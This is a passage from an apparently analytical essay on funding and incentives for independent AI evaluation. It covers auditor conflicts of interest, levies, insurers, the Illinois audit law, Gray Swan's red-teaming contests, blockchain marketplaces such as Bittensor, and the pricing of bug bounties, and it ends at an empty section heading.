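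A levy avoids the free-rider problem by making everyone pay. Suppose twelve firms sell chest X-ray models, with combined sales of $9 million. Testing all twelve would cost $360,000, and re-checking a fifth of them would add $72,000 on average, so a levy of 4.8% of sales would cover both. A firm with sales of $200,000 would pay $9,600 for a test that would cost $30,000 if it bought one itself. A firm with sales of $2 million would pay $96,000 and would probably object.

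Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a voluntary common fund that leading AI companies would pay into. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would convene them and make the first contribution. Pooling the money would weaken the tie between each developer and its evaluator. But the companies would still share an interest in lenient evaluators, and any of them could stop contributing after a bad report. They could not withdraw from a compulsory levy, or choose their evaluators if someone else assigned them by lottery.

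An insurer loses its own money if it believes a false report. Suppose a serious failure of the diagnostic model would lead to $5 million in claims, and the yearly chance of one is 1% if the model is sound and 5% if it isn't. The insurer should expect to pay out $50,000 a year on a sound model and $250,000 on an unsound one, so it has good reason to spend $30,000 on a test to find out which it is insuring. The software firm can then earn a lower premium by fixing the problems the test finds. Tomei and colleagues describe a similar effect in commercial property, where rising premiums led owners in disaster-prone areas to put on new roofs.

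The insurer cares only about the claims it expects to pay. If half of the patients whose pneumonia the model misses never find out, their injuries don't affect the premium. Tomei and colleagues also point out that many products share the same upstream models and could all fail together, which makes the risk hard to assess. An insurer that cannot estimate a risk may refuse to cover it, in which case nobody orders the test.

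Governments can also buy evaluations directly. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has a small contract to help the European AI Office, an EU body, assess the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Most of its money comes from donors. METR takes no funding from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of the leading developers, though it makes heavy use of free tokens (credit for running models). An evaluator in this position can offend a developer without losing funding, but it may still depend on the developer's goodwill for access. Donors can also lose interest, and Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support for such work "unpredictable and insufficient".

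Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed regulatory markets. The government would set a level of safety and license private regulators to achieve it, and each developer would have to hire one. Competition would reward regulators for finding cheaper and better methods, and the rules could change faster than legislation does. But Gujarat's original system also let factories choose among licensed auditors, and licensing did not keep the auditors honest. The government would have to measure results itself and withdraw licences from regulators that fell short. It could measure everyday errors in medical software, but a disaster that happens once in twenty years would come too late to show which regulator had been careless.

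### Who hires the auditors under the new rules

Until recently, AI developers decided for themselves whether to involve outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes how its member companies use third-party assessments "where appropriate" to confirm their own results or add expertise they lack. Evaluators and governments have since begun to write rules, but these mostly let the developer choose the evaluator.

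Evaluators set the first standard themselves. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founders include METR, the research organisation RAND and the AI testing group Transluce, published minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to Dave and colleagues, these cover access to models, pay that depends on the outcome, and the recusal of evaluators with a conflict of interest. The European AI Office has endorsed the main provisions. Evaluators can cite the conditions when a developer offers too little access or a bonus for favourable results. However, a developer that accepts all of them can still hire a different evaluator the following year.

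In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with US President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company has until 31 December to hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, but there is no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The companies therefore choose their own auditors, and will do so before they know exactly what the auditors are to check, because the control standards are not due until January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). In an opinion article, *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) says the accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI audits,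 so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 if their annual revenue is above $500 million. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on what the auditor finds. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

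The ban on results-based fees rules out a bonus for a clean report but does not remove the conflict of interest. The testing company in the earlier example also earned a fixed fee, and the whole $40,000 came from the risk of losing future contracts. Illinois developers may replace an auditor they find too strict, and the audit provisions don't limit how long they can keep a lenient one. The audit examines whether the developer has followed the Act's rules, including its own published safety framework, but does not require the auditor to test any models. A developer that faithfully follows a weak framework could therefore pass.

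Illinois already has part of a levy system. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm's guide to the Act, large developers must each pay a share of the state agency's administrative costs. If legislators amended the law, the agency could collect audit fees in the same way and choose the auditors at random.

### Objections to taking the choice away

A lottery needs enough qualified evaluators to draw from. While the Illinois bill was pending, the technology trade group CCIA argued that no credible independent audit industry existed yet, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The shortage may be worst in red teaming. In Kahn (2026), *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says fewer people are now both able and willing to red team the leading models, because attacking AI agents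 takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot did.

Strict recusal makes the shortage of evaluators worse. Suppose five evaluators are good enough to test the models of six developers, and each already works for three of them. If evaluators can't test their own clients' models, each developer has an average of 2.5 candidates left, and some may have none.

The supply of evaluators also depends on the fee. When Gujarat's fee rose to cover the cost of the work, more auditors applied than the experiment needed. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become a fairly competent red teamer without years of experience. Gray Swan now runs practice challenges and awards training certificates, and steady demand from compulsory audits would give other companies a reason to train people too. But a higher fee may take longer to increase the supply of evaluators for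 advanced AI, because they have no settled routine, whereas Gujarat's auditors used standard methods to measure a fixed list of pollutants. Longer assignments would also help, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business. If the developer cannot dismiss the evaluator during that time, the evaluator has little to gain from pleasing it.

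Developers also worry about secrecy, with some reason. The breach at Mercor showed how one supplier to several rivals can put all their secrets at risk, and an evaluator may also see unreleased models. The Illinois Act lets developers require auditors to work on their premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions make leaks less likely, but a hostile developer could use them to slow an auditor down. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details from the published report, and they need only send the state the redacted copy. They must describe and justify what they remove as far as confidentiality allows, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing.

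Cost is a more serious objection for small firms than for large ones. A $500,000 audit would be 0.1% of revenue for a company just large enough to fall under the Illinois rules. The firm with the X-ray model is much too small for the Act to cover, and the same audit would probably bankrupt it. Its product still needs independent testing, which is an argument for sharing the cost through a levy or premiums.

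Finally, companies may capture whoever chooses the evaluators. A lottery removes discretion over each assignment, but somebody still has to decide who is qualified to enter, and developers may influence that decision because they are likely to have the most detailed views on it. A lottery also doesn't stop an evaluator's staff from hoping for a better-paid job at a company they are testing. The government could make them wait a year before taking one, but fewer skilled people might then become evaluators. A more robust safeguard is to have a separately funded group re-check a random sample of the work, since a company would then have to win over both groups.

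### Gray Swan's two roles

Gray Swan shows how these conflicts can arise within a single company. It helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models before release, and it also runs public contests that compare those developers' models. In October 2026 it launched its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the AI developer Reflection AI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are therefore both clients and sponsors of the company that compares their models.

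The published results do not look like crude favouritism. In the contest reported in March 2026, attackers succeeded 17 times as often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, though both companies are Gray Swan clients. Having several rival clients may also protect Gray Swan from pressure to favour one. If five clients each paid a fifth of its revenue, flattering one might please that client, but it would make the other four look worse and give them reason to object.

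That protection does not cover how hard the tests are. An easier contest would make all the clients look safer, so none of them would have a reason to complain. Gray Swan's private tests also give its clients practice that other developers lack, much as a benchmark publisher that sells practice tasks can raise its customers' scores.

Readers also see only part of what Gray Swan knows. According to Kahn, its public platform now offers only models with guardrails. Gray Swan sometimes tests models without guardrails in private contests, whose participants sign confidentiality agreements. A client's worst results may therefore stay private, though there are good reasons not to publish working attacks on an unprotected model.

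Barring Gray Swan from ranking its clients would remove the conflict of interest, but it would also exclude one of the few companies with the skill to do the ranking. Gray Swan could instead publish a list of its clients and the share of revenue from each, and commit to the attack scenarios before it sees any scores. A public body could then pay another evaluator to repeat a random fifth of the tests. The UK AI Security Institute, which co-sponsored Gray Swan's 2025 contest, would be an obvious candidate.

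## Decentralised marketplaces: escrow, stakes and verified computation

The audit reforms in Gujarat relied on a regulator that every factory had to deal with and a central fund that paid the auditors. Strangers who trade models and datasets online may share no such institution. Decentralised marketplaces try to do without one by using a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single company can alter it. A smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, collects and pays out money under rules that both sides can read in advance.

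### Escrow

In escrow, the buyer deposits the money at the start, and a third party or a smart contract holds it until the work passes an agreed test. Suppose the software firm deposits $20,000 for corrected labels. If the labels raise the diagnostic model's accuracy on held-out data by at least 2 percentage points, the cleaner receives the money, even if the firm objects. Otherwise, the firm gets a refund.

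All-or-nothing payment needs a precise test. If the holdout has only 400 scans, chance moves the score by about 2 points either way. A cleaner whose corrections don't improve the model would still collect the $20,000 about 16% of the time, and one who truly improves it by 4 points would go unpaid just as often.

A smart contract also can't train a model or analyse an X-ray, so it relies on an oracle, a service that feeds it outside information. Allen and colleagues point out that an oracle can ensure that a score came from a particular source but not that the score is right. SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services, releases payment from escrow on delivery, which is easy to confirm, but a wrong diagnosis also counts as delivered.

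### How large a stake must be

A stake is money that a participant deposits and loses if found to have cheated. *SoK* (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of blockchain-based AI, describes Fraction AI, a data platform where contributors who submit poor data can lose some of their stake and reputation.

Suppose a tester could collect a $1,000 fee for a report she has simply made up. Write g for this gain, p for the probability that the marketplace catches her and S for her stake. If it catches her, it withholds the fee and takes the stake, so on average cheating earns her

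(1 − p)·g − p·S.

This is negative, and cheating doesn't pay, if

S > g·(1 − p)/p.

If a cheat has a 5% chance of being caught, the stake must exceed $19,000, or 19 times the fee. More frequent checks reduce the required stake but cost more money. The table assumes that a check costs $400 and always exposes a cheat, that the marketplace holds the stake for three months, and that the tester borrows it at 12% a year.

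| Chance of being caught | Stake needed | Interest on the stake | Average cost of checks | Total cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $19,000 | $570 | $20 | $590 |
| 20% | $4,000 | $120 | $80 | $200 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $30 | $200 | $230 |

Large stakes favour evaluators who already have money. A big testing company that borrows at 4% would pay $190 in interest, compared with the freelancer's $570, and many freelancers couldn't borrow $19,000 at all. Someone with four jobs in progress would need four stakes. A marketplace that wants small or poor evaluators to take part should check work more often and require smaller stakes.

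Testers can also lose their stakes for honest mistakes, which are common in red teaming. In the earlier example of two honest teams, there was a 24% chance that the second would find a flaw the first had missed. Suppose the marketplace re-checks 5% of jobs and takes the first team's $19,000 stake whenever this happens. An honest tester would then lose an average of $228 a job, almost a quarter of her fee. It is safer to take the stake only for failures that can be confirmed from a log, such as not running the agreed tests.

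### Testing data and models that stay secret

A trusted execution environment is isolated hardware that can run a program on secret inputs and certify which program ran. The hospitals could send it their encrypted X-rays, and the software firm could send its validation set and training program. The hardware would train the model, release only the score, and sign a certificate containing a digital fingerprint of the dataset. The firm would learn that the X-rays add, say, 6 points of accuracy without seeing them, which eases Arrow's paradox. After paying, it could use the fingerprint to check that it had received the dataset that was tested.

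The hardware could help testers in the same way. The tester who discovered that the diagnostic model relies on one hospital's stamp could submit her test scans, and the firm could submit its model. The hardware would report only that the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% on her scans, and would release the scans to the firm once it paid.

The certificate doesn't show that the test was a good one. If the validation labels are wrong, the hardware will still certify the meaningless score. A seller could also run twenty tests and show buyers only the best result, unless the marketplace records every run. Buyers can cheat too, for instance with a program that outputs pieces of an X-ray disguised as a score, so both sides need to agree on the program beforehand. They must also trust the manufacturer not to have kept a copy of the hardware's secret key, and attackers may still break into the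 hardware.

Agreeing on the program is difficult if it is a trade secret. Allen and colleagues describe a possible solution, in which a language model inside the hardware reads the code and publishes a report on its weaknesses. But the quality of the report depends on the language model's judgement.

Zero-knowledge proofs replace the trusted hardware with mathematics, letting someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. The software firm could publish a fingerprint of its model and prove that the matching model reads 2,700 of 3,000 public test scans correctly, while keeping the weights secret. The proof would not show that clinics were getting the same model, because it covers a fixed file, not whatever is running on the firm's computers. Proofs also take longer to produce for bigger models.

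Fraud proofs are a cheaper alternative. The marketplace accepts a result unless somebody challenges it, and has a procedure for settling disputes. This works only if people keep checking results. If checkers are paid with a share of the cheat's stake, they will seldom earn anything when cheating is rare, and may stop checking.

The certificates also need a source of demand. An April 2026 post on the blog Data Leverage suggests that this could come from regulators, public and corporate buyers, insurers, consumers, and developers who want to set their products apart. The post names the added cost as the main drawback.

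### Oraichain's paid test cases

Oraichain supplies AI outputs, such as credit scores and price predictions, to smart contracts. Each request comes with test cases, and the model's provider gets paid only if the model reaches a minimum score on them. The fee is split among the provider, the validators who process the request, and the people who supplied the test cases. Providers set their own rates, and their reputations affect how often they are selected.

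Paying benchmark makers for each use gives them a continuing income, which few of them have. If clinics pay $2 a scan and 10% goes to the radiologists whose benchmark cost $90,000, the radiologists would recover that cost after 450,000 scans. But providers can record the test scans, so the radiologists would have to spend some of their income on new ones.

A short test also rejects some good models and passes some poor ones. If a clinic attaches 20 test scans and requires 18 correct answers, a model that is right 90% of the time has a 68% chance of passing, and one that is right 80% of the time has a 21% chance. With 100 test scans and a pass mark of 85, those chances become 96% and 13%. Running 100 test scans for every real one would be too expensive, so it would make more sense to test each model once a week and apply the result to all that week's requests.

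### How Bittensor turns scores into money

Bittensor is a much larger experiment. Maymin (2026), in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, counts 128 subnets, each a separate market for one kind of AI work, such as generating images or predicting how proteins fold. Contributors called miners do the work, and validators score it. Miners as a group receive 41% of a subnet's rewards, validators as a group also receive 41%, and the subnet's owner gets the other 18%.

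Investors bear most of the cost. In March 2026, Bittensor was issuing about $1.2 million of its currency, TAO, each day, which dilutes existing holders. *State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026) puts the network's revenue at just over $17 million a year, or about 4% of the value of a year's new tokens at March prices. Both writers disclose a financial interest in Bittensor.

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, set out the rule for dividing the miners' rewards. Validator i has stake Sᵢ and gives miner j a score Wᵢⱼ. The network caps each miner's scores at W̄ⱼ, the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake were willing to give. It then calculates

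Rⱼ = Σᵢ Sᵢ · min(Wᵢⱼ, W̄ⱼ),

and miner j's share of the rewards is Rⱼ divided by the total for all miners.

The cap limits what a dishonest minority can do. Suppose honest validators score a good model 0.8 and a bad one 0.2, while dishonest validators, who are friends of the bad model's owner, score the good model 0 and the bad one 1.

| Dishonest validators' share of the stake | Bad model's reward without the cap | Bad model's reward with the cap |
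|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 25% |
| 45% | 56% | 31% |
| 55% | 64% | 100% |

Once dishonest validators hold more than half of the stake, the cap cuts the good model's scores to zero and the friend receives the whole reward.

Stakes here mainly provide voting power. A validator whose scores differ from the other validators' earns less, but she does not lose her stake under these formulas. Her pay depends on the size of her stake and on how consistently she has supported the miners that the subnet as a whole rewards. Other investors can add money to her stake in return for a share of her earnings, so a skilled evaluator with no savings can take part if investors recognise her skill.

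### Copying the scores

Paying validators for agreement gives them a reason to copy. According to Bittensor, the scores have to be public so that everyone can confirm that the rewards are fair. A lazy validator can therefore read the others' scores, work out the stake-weighted median for each miner and submit that. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* explains that many large copiers earned more for each token staked than any honest validator, because they were always closest to the consensus, and that they also avoided the cost of testing. If every validator copied, the scores would no longer contain information about the miners' work. Peer-prediction rules that correct for chance agreement would not stop copying either, because a copier's scores match the others' for each particular miner.

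Bittensor's main defence against copying is to delay the release of scores. Validators submit them in encrypted form, and the network reveals them after one or more 72-minute periods. Copiers then have only old scores to use, and they lose money if the miners' performance has changed in the meantime. Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0* dates one version of this system to December 2024. TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* quotes a staking company as saying that copiers no longer have a meaningful advantage, but the company was promoting its own service.

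The delay does not help when rankings barely change. If the same diagnostic model has been the best for six months, last week's scores are as good as today's. Bittensor's guide acknowledges that nothing can prevent copying in that case and advises subnet owners to choose tasks that require constant improvement. That is poor advice for medical software, where a clinic may want a model that stays the same for years and an evaluator who keeps checking it anyway.

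### Who earns the tokens

Lui and Sun analysed 6.7 million daily records from March 2023 to February 2025, covering all 64 subnets then active. In the typical subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of the wallets together held a majority of the stake, enough to control the scores in the way the table shows. These figures count wallets rather than people, and one investor may own several wallets, while an exchange may hold many customers' money in a single wallet.

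Stake predicted earnings much better than performance did. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means two quantities rise and fall together exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | Stake and reward | Performance and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80 to 0.95 | About 0.50 |
| Miners | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

"Performance" here is Bittensor's own trust score, which measures agreement among validators. The study therefore shows that miners whom the validators trusted earned slightly more, but not whether better models did. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI platform.

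They suggest capping the stake that counts towards each wallet's votes at the 88th percentile. In their data, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1% or 2% to about 20%. Counting votes by money instead of by person was meant to stop people from gaining votes by opening more wallets, but under the cap a large investor could do so by dividing her stake among fifty of them.

Bittensor changed its rules the day after the study's data ended. Each subnet now has its own token, and investors determine how the network divides new TAO among subnets. At first each subnet's share depended on its token's price, but since November 2025 it has depended on how much money investors move into or out of the subnet. Subnets that attract money receive more TAO, which helps them attract more money.

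Prices are an unreliable guide to quality in such a system. Maymin found that the tokens of small subnets gained about 1% a day more than those of large ones. When new TAO is used to buy a subnet's token, the token's price rises by about 2Δτ/τ, where Δτ is the amount of TAO added and τ is the amount already in the pool that backs the token. Adding 10 TAO raises the price by 2% if the pool holds 1,000 and by 0.2% if it holds 10,000, however good the subnet's models are. When Bittensor halved the supply of new TAO in December 2025, the small subnets' advantage fell from 1.17% a day to 0.51%, close to the halving that the formula predicts.

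The new rule also gave subnets a reason not to pay their miners. A miner who sells her tokens takes money out of the subnet, which reduces its share of new TAO. The subnet can prevent this by destroying the miners' rewards before they receive them. On 16 April 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of these rewards, according to Gaspar, and only 20 were destroying none. The miners may have had other income, but in those 67 subnets the scores had almost no effect on what the network paid them.

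Value is also uneven across subnets. Gaspar found that the top ten made up 32% of the sum of all subnet token prices in May 2026. TAO Daily's *A Sneak Peek Into Yuma’s Latest “State of Bittensor” Report* gives the top fifth of subnets about 56% of total market value and says this concentration has been gradually declining. These figures do not show whether control within each subnet has become less concentrated since Lui and Sun's study.

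### What a platform should run itself

Buyers prefer a marketplace with many sellers, and sellers prefer one with many buyers, so one marketplace may end up with most of the trade. Its owner could then raise fees or favour its own products. Allen and colleagues discuss an alternative that the economist Gur Huberman and his co-authors call a "monopoly without a monopolist". Everyone uses the same system, but nobody owns it, and competing firms provide its services. In Resonance, a proposed market for computing power, brokers would compete for the right to match buyers with sellers.

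Giving up control can also benefit the platform's founder. Suppose the founder of a new marketplace promises the hospitals that its commission will stay at 5%. The hospitals may refuse to join because they expect the commission to rise to 30% once all their customers have moved there. If the commission is written into a smart contract that the founder can't change, the hospitals can believe the promise. But the founder then can't correct a bad rule either.

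Outsiders need to be able to verify that the founder has given up control. In April 2026, Covenant AI, which ran three of Bittensor's top 15 subnets, left the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026) reports that Covenant AI alleged the co-founder Jacob Steeves still had authority over the network and called the promise of decentralisation "a lie". The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that it also accused him of suspending payments to its subnets, which he said he had no power to do. Gaspar writes that Steeves rebutted many of the allegations, but that Bittensor was still working towards fully decentralised governance by the end of 2026.

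Covenant sold its tokens as it left, and TAO fell by 24% within hours. A $19,000 stake held in TAO would have shrunk to $14,440, which would deter only cheats who stood to gain less than $760. Marketplaces can avoid this problem by taking stakes in dollars or in a digital currency tied to the dollar.

Central control has advantages too. Allen and colleagues cite a study of a vehicle-rental marketplace that began setting prices itself instead of letting owners set them. Customers paid less, and owners' total revenue rose even though their revenue per rental hour fell. The marketplace had data on demand across all the vehicles, while each owner knew only about their own. A data marketplace that had tested every dataset might have a similar advantage in setting prices.

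Allen and colleagues leave open which services a platform should run. There is a good case for leaving evaluation to independent firms, because a marketplace that takes a 10% commission would lose $8,000 if a bad report stopped the $80,000 sale of the diagnostic model. But if sellers choose the evaluator, the developer-pays problem returns. The platform could instead assign evaluators at random, hold the fees in escrow and keep a public record of results. Sellers could hire whom they like for cleaning and fine-tuning, which need less protection because buyers can measure much of their effect.

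### Little experiment with prices

Allen and colleagues compare eleven decentralised marketplaces for data and models. All of them use blockchains to process payments, but most set prices in familiar ways.

| Who or what determines the price | Marketplaces |
|---|---|
| The platform | Grass (web data), Hivemapper (street images) |
| The seller | SingularityNET and Oraichain (AI services), Sentient GRID (use of models), IOTA (sensor data), Story Protocol (rights to creative work) |
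| Buyer and seller together | Oasis (private data) |
| Supply and demand, through an automatic formula | Ocean Protocol (optional), Vana (personal data) |
| Validators' scores | Bittensor |

Platforms or sellers commonly set prices on ordinary websites, and Allen and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear what decentralisation changes apart from the payments. A company that both sides trust could provide escrow, stakes and trusted hardware without a blockchain. Of the eleven marketplaces, only Oraichain has a separate fee for people who supply tests.

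New payment formulas can easily go wrong. *PredictChain* (Pisano, Patterson and Seneviratne, 2023) proposed paying for a dataset in proportion to its size multiplied by the accuracy of the model trained on it. If the hospitals uploaded every X-ray twice, accuracy would hardly change, but their payment would roughly double.

Bittensor could be useful for comparing payment rules because each subnet's owner writes their own, but existing subnets also differ in their tasks, investors and participants, so comparing them would reveal little about the effects of the rules. A fairer experiment would give randomly chosen groups of testers the same model and pay each group under a different rule. An independent team could then count the real flaws each group found.

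## Changing rewards as attackers and defenders improve

Even a payment rule that performed best in such an experiment might not stay the best for long. Attackers get better tools, which makes old flaws easier to exploit. Defenders repair the obvious flaws, so testers have to work longer to find the next one. A reward the software firm sets today may be far too low for a dangerous flaw next year.

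### What an attack costs

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring a system's security by its cost to break, the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it. Cryptographers already judged codes this way. A system that costs $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100, unless the attacker can use the same attack on ten or more victims.

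A reward can measure this cost. Suppose the software firm pays $5,000 for every new flaw in its diagnostic model, repairs each one, and eventually stops getting reports. Schechter reasons that anyone who could find a flaw for less would have claimed the money, so the model must cost at least $5,000 to break. The firm could also offer $1,000 for a flaw in a rival's model. If somebody sells it one, the rival's model costs at most $1,000 to break, and the firm can advertise the difference. A trusted third party would confirm the purchase and keep the flaw secret, because otherwise the rival would repair it. With a medical model, that secrecy would leave patients exposed to a fixable flaw.

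Competition among testers lowers the attack cost that can be inferred from an unclaimed reward. Suppose a search finds a flaw half the time, but a tester expects someone else to report it first in three cases out of five. She then expects to earn the reward on one search in five, so a $5,000 reward is worth pursuing only if a search costs less than $1,000. An attacker needs two such searches on average, so the unclaimed reward is evidence that an attack costs about $2,000 or more, but only if capable testers know about the offer.

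The same attack on an AI model may fail many times before it works. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker spends an average of c/p per success. At ten cents an attempt and a success rate of 1%, that is $10. Safety training that halves the success rate doubles the cost to $20, and a tool that then halves the cost of each attempt brings it back to $10.

The success rate per attempt alone can make a model look safer than it is. In tests for Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Attempts seldom worked, but at least one succeeded in most scenarios outside biology and chemistry. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, 200 attempts would have an 87% chance of producing at least one success.

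### Rewards that rise until somebody claims them

The firm may have no idea what a flaw costs to find. Schechter's answer was to start with a low reward and raise it over time, and Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, analysed this scheme as a kind of auction. The reward climbs until a tester reports a flaw, then drops back to its starting level and climbs again. If it starts at R₀ and rises by r a day, then v flaws over T days cost the firm at most

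v·R₀ + r·T.

Suppose a firm tests its model for 180 days before launch. The reward for finding a flaw starts at $200, rises by $20 a day, and returns to $200 after each payout. Fifteen flaws would cost the firm at most $6,600, compared with $15,000 at a fixed $1,000 each.

Testers may hold flaws back to get a better price. If there is a chance h each day that somebody else will report the same flaw, a tester gains by waiting another day as long as the current reward R satisfies

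R < r·(1 − h)/h.

If r is $20 and h is 2%, she will wait until the reward reaches $980. If h is 10%, she will report the flaw immediately for $200. (Reports of other flaws would also reset the reward, giving her another reason not to wait.) The final price therefore depends on how much competition testers expect as well as how hard the flaw was to find.

Testers could also agree to wait for a higher reward. Ozment suggests keeping the number of testers secret, so that no group can be sure it includes everyone. The firm can cheat too, by having an accomplice report a planted flaw whenever the reward gets too high, or by ending the auction early. Ozment suggests that the firm promise a minimum budget or duration and put the money in escrow. An accomplice would then have to collect the reward from the third party holding the money, which makes the cheating harder to hide.

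A tester who waits to report a flaw does little harm before launch, when no patient depends on the model. Once clinics are using it, a month's delay can mean that the model keeps missing pneumonia cases for that month. A fixed reward is safer at that stage, and Ozment allows for one. But it may cost more than the firm expects, because reports often surge when customers start using a product in conditions that testers hadn't tried.

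### What a flaw is worth to the buyer

A rising reward shows the least testers will accept, but the company also needs to know the most it should pay. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, model a race in which honest and malicious hackers compete to find severe flaws first. In their model, the best reward depends on how much the company would lose in an attack, how much attackers would gain, and how much honest hackers value their reputation. A higher reward makes honest hackers search harder and win more often, but the company pays more each time they win. In a private programme, the company should invite fewer honest hackers than the number of attackers it expects, and more as that number grows, but few companies could estimate the number of attackers confidently.

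Repairs change the value of the flaws that remain. Suppose a successful attack would cost the software firm $500,000, and an attacker needs only one flaw. If N flaws remain and attackers have an independent chance a of finding each, removing one lowers the chance of an attack by

a·(1 − a)^(N−1).

| Situation | Flaws left | Chance that attackers find each one | Value of removing one |
|---|---|---|---|
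| At launch | 100 | 5% | $160 |
| Most flaws repaired | 3 | 5% | $22,600 |
| Only very obscure flaws left | 3 | 0.5% | $2,500 |

At launch, removing a single flaw is almost worthless because attackers have 99 others to choose from. Removing all 100 would be worth $497,000. The security expert Dan Geer's 2014 proposal that the government buy every software flaw at six-figure prices faced the same problem. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* notes that he thought this would work only if flaws were scarce. The software firm should therefore remove as many flaws as it can through its own testing before it opens a bounty. Gal-Or and colleagues also recommend that bounties supplement internal testing rather than replace it.

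As flaws become scarcer, the firm should be willing to pay more for each one, unless the remaining flaws are also much harder for attackers to find. But testers also have a harder time finding them, so they want more money. If testers need $5,000 to look for a flaw whose removal is worth $2,500, the firm should spend its money on something else. A new AI model can quickly change this. If it raises attackers' chance of finding each obscure flaw from 0.5% to 5%, removing one is worth $22,600 again, and the model may also make the search cheaper for testers.

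### When reports cost almost nothing to write

Writing a report used to take long enough to discourage guesses. If a report takes $200 worth of a tester's time and the bounty is $5,000, she gains by filing it only if she thinks it has at least a 4% chance of being valid. If an AI model can write the report for $1, a one-in-5,000 chance is enough, but the buyer still has to read every report.

Write B for the bounty, t for the cost of triage per report and s for the share of reports that are valid. Each valid report then costs the buyer

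B + t/s.

The table uses a bounty of $5,000 and a triage cost of $150 a report.

| Share of reports that are valid | Reports read for each valid one | Triage cost per valid report | Total cost per valid report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | $750 | $5,750 |
| 2% | 50 | $7,500 | $12,500 |

When only 2% of reports are valid, the buyer spends more on reading reports than on paying bounties. Valid reports also wait longer. An engineer who can handle four reports a day reaches a valid one every day or two when 20% are valid, but only about every twelve working days when 2% are. Halving the bounty would barely help, because a report that costs $1 to produce would still be worth filing with a one in 2,500 chance of earning the bounty. It would also halve careful testers' income.

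Software can do some of the sorting if each report includes an attack that the buyer can run. In its May 2026 post *Raising the bar*, GitHub announced that it would require a working demonstration of every flaw. Researchers may use AI if they check its output. Suppose that only 20 of 1,000 reports are valid, and an automatic test costing $2 a report accepts all the valid ones and 5% of the rest. Engineers then read 69 reports instead of 1,000. If each takes $150 of their time, triage costs about $620 per valid report instead of $7,500.

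Such a test suits flaws that a computer can recognise, like a crash or a stolen password. The diagnostic model may instead misread a scan, and the firm would need a radiologist to confirm the diagnosis.

### Charging people to report

A fee can replace the effort that used to discourage guesses. Schechter's scheme, as Ozment describes it, could charge testers for the cost of handling each report. A gentler version is a deposit that the buyer returns if the report is valid. With a bounty B and a deposit d, a reporter whose chance of being right is p gains on average only if

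p·B > (1 − p)·d, or p > d/(B + d).

For a $5,000 bounty, a $50 deposit deters people whose chance of being right is below 1%, and a $500 deposit deters those whose chance is below 9%. The deposit should vary with the bounty, because a $50 deposit on a $250 bounty deters anyone whose chance is below 17%.

Whether reporters will risk a deposit depends on how likely they think their report is to be accepted. Someone who believes a chatbot's confident but mistaken account of a flaw will pay the deposit, at least until she has lost a few.

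Like a large stake, the bigger deposit shuts out some good testers. A tester whose reports are right 60% of the time still earns $2,800 a report on average, but she has about a 6% chance of losing three deposits in a row, or $1,500. A student, or a tester in a poor country, may not have $500. People who stumble on a flaw while using the product may decide that reporting it isn't worth the risk. Honest testers would also lose deposits for reporting flaws that others had already found, unless the buyer refunds those too.

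Deposits give a buyer more reason to cheat by rejecting a valid report, since it would gain the $500 deposit as well as save the $5,000 bounty. A third party should hold the deposits, and the buyer should not receive the forfeited ones.

Buyers can ration their attention by track record instead of charging a fee. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, initially lets people without a good record file up to four reports on programmes that require one. It also handles reports from people with a strong record sooner. Newcomers wait longer instead of paying, but someone who opens ten accounts may get forty attempts, so HackerOne has to check identities.

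### How bounty programmes changed in 2026

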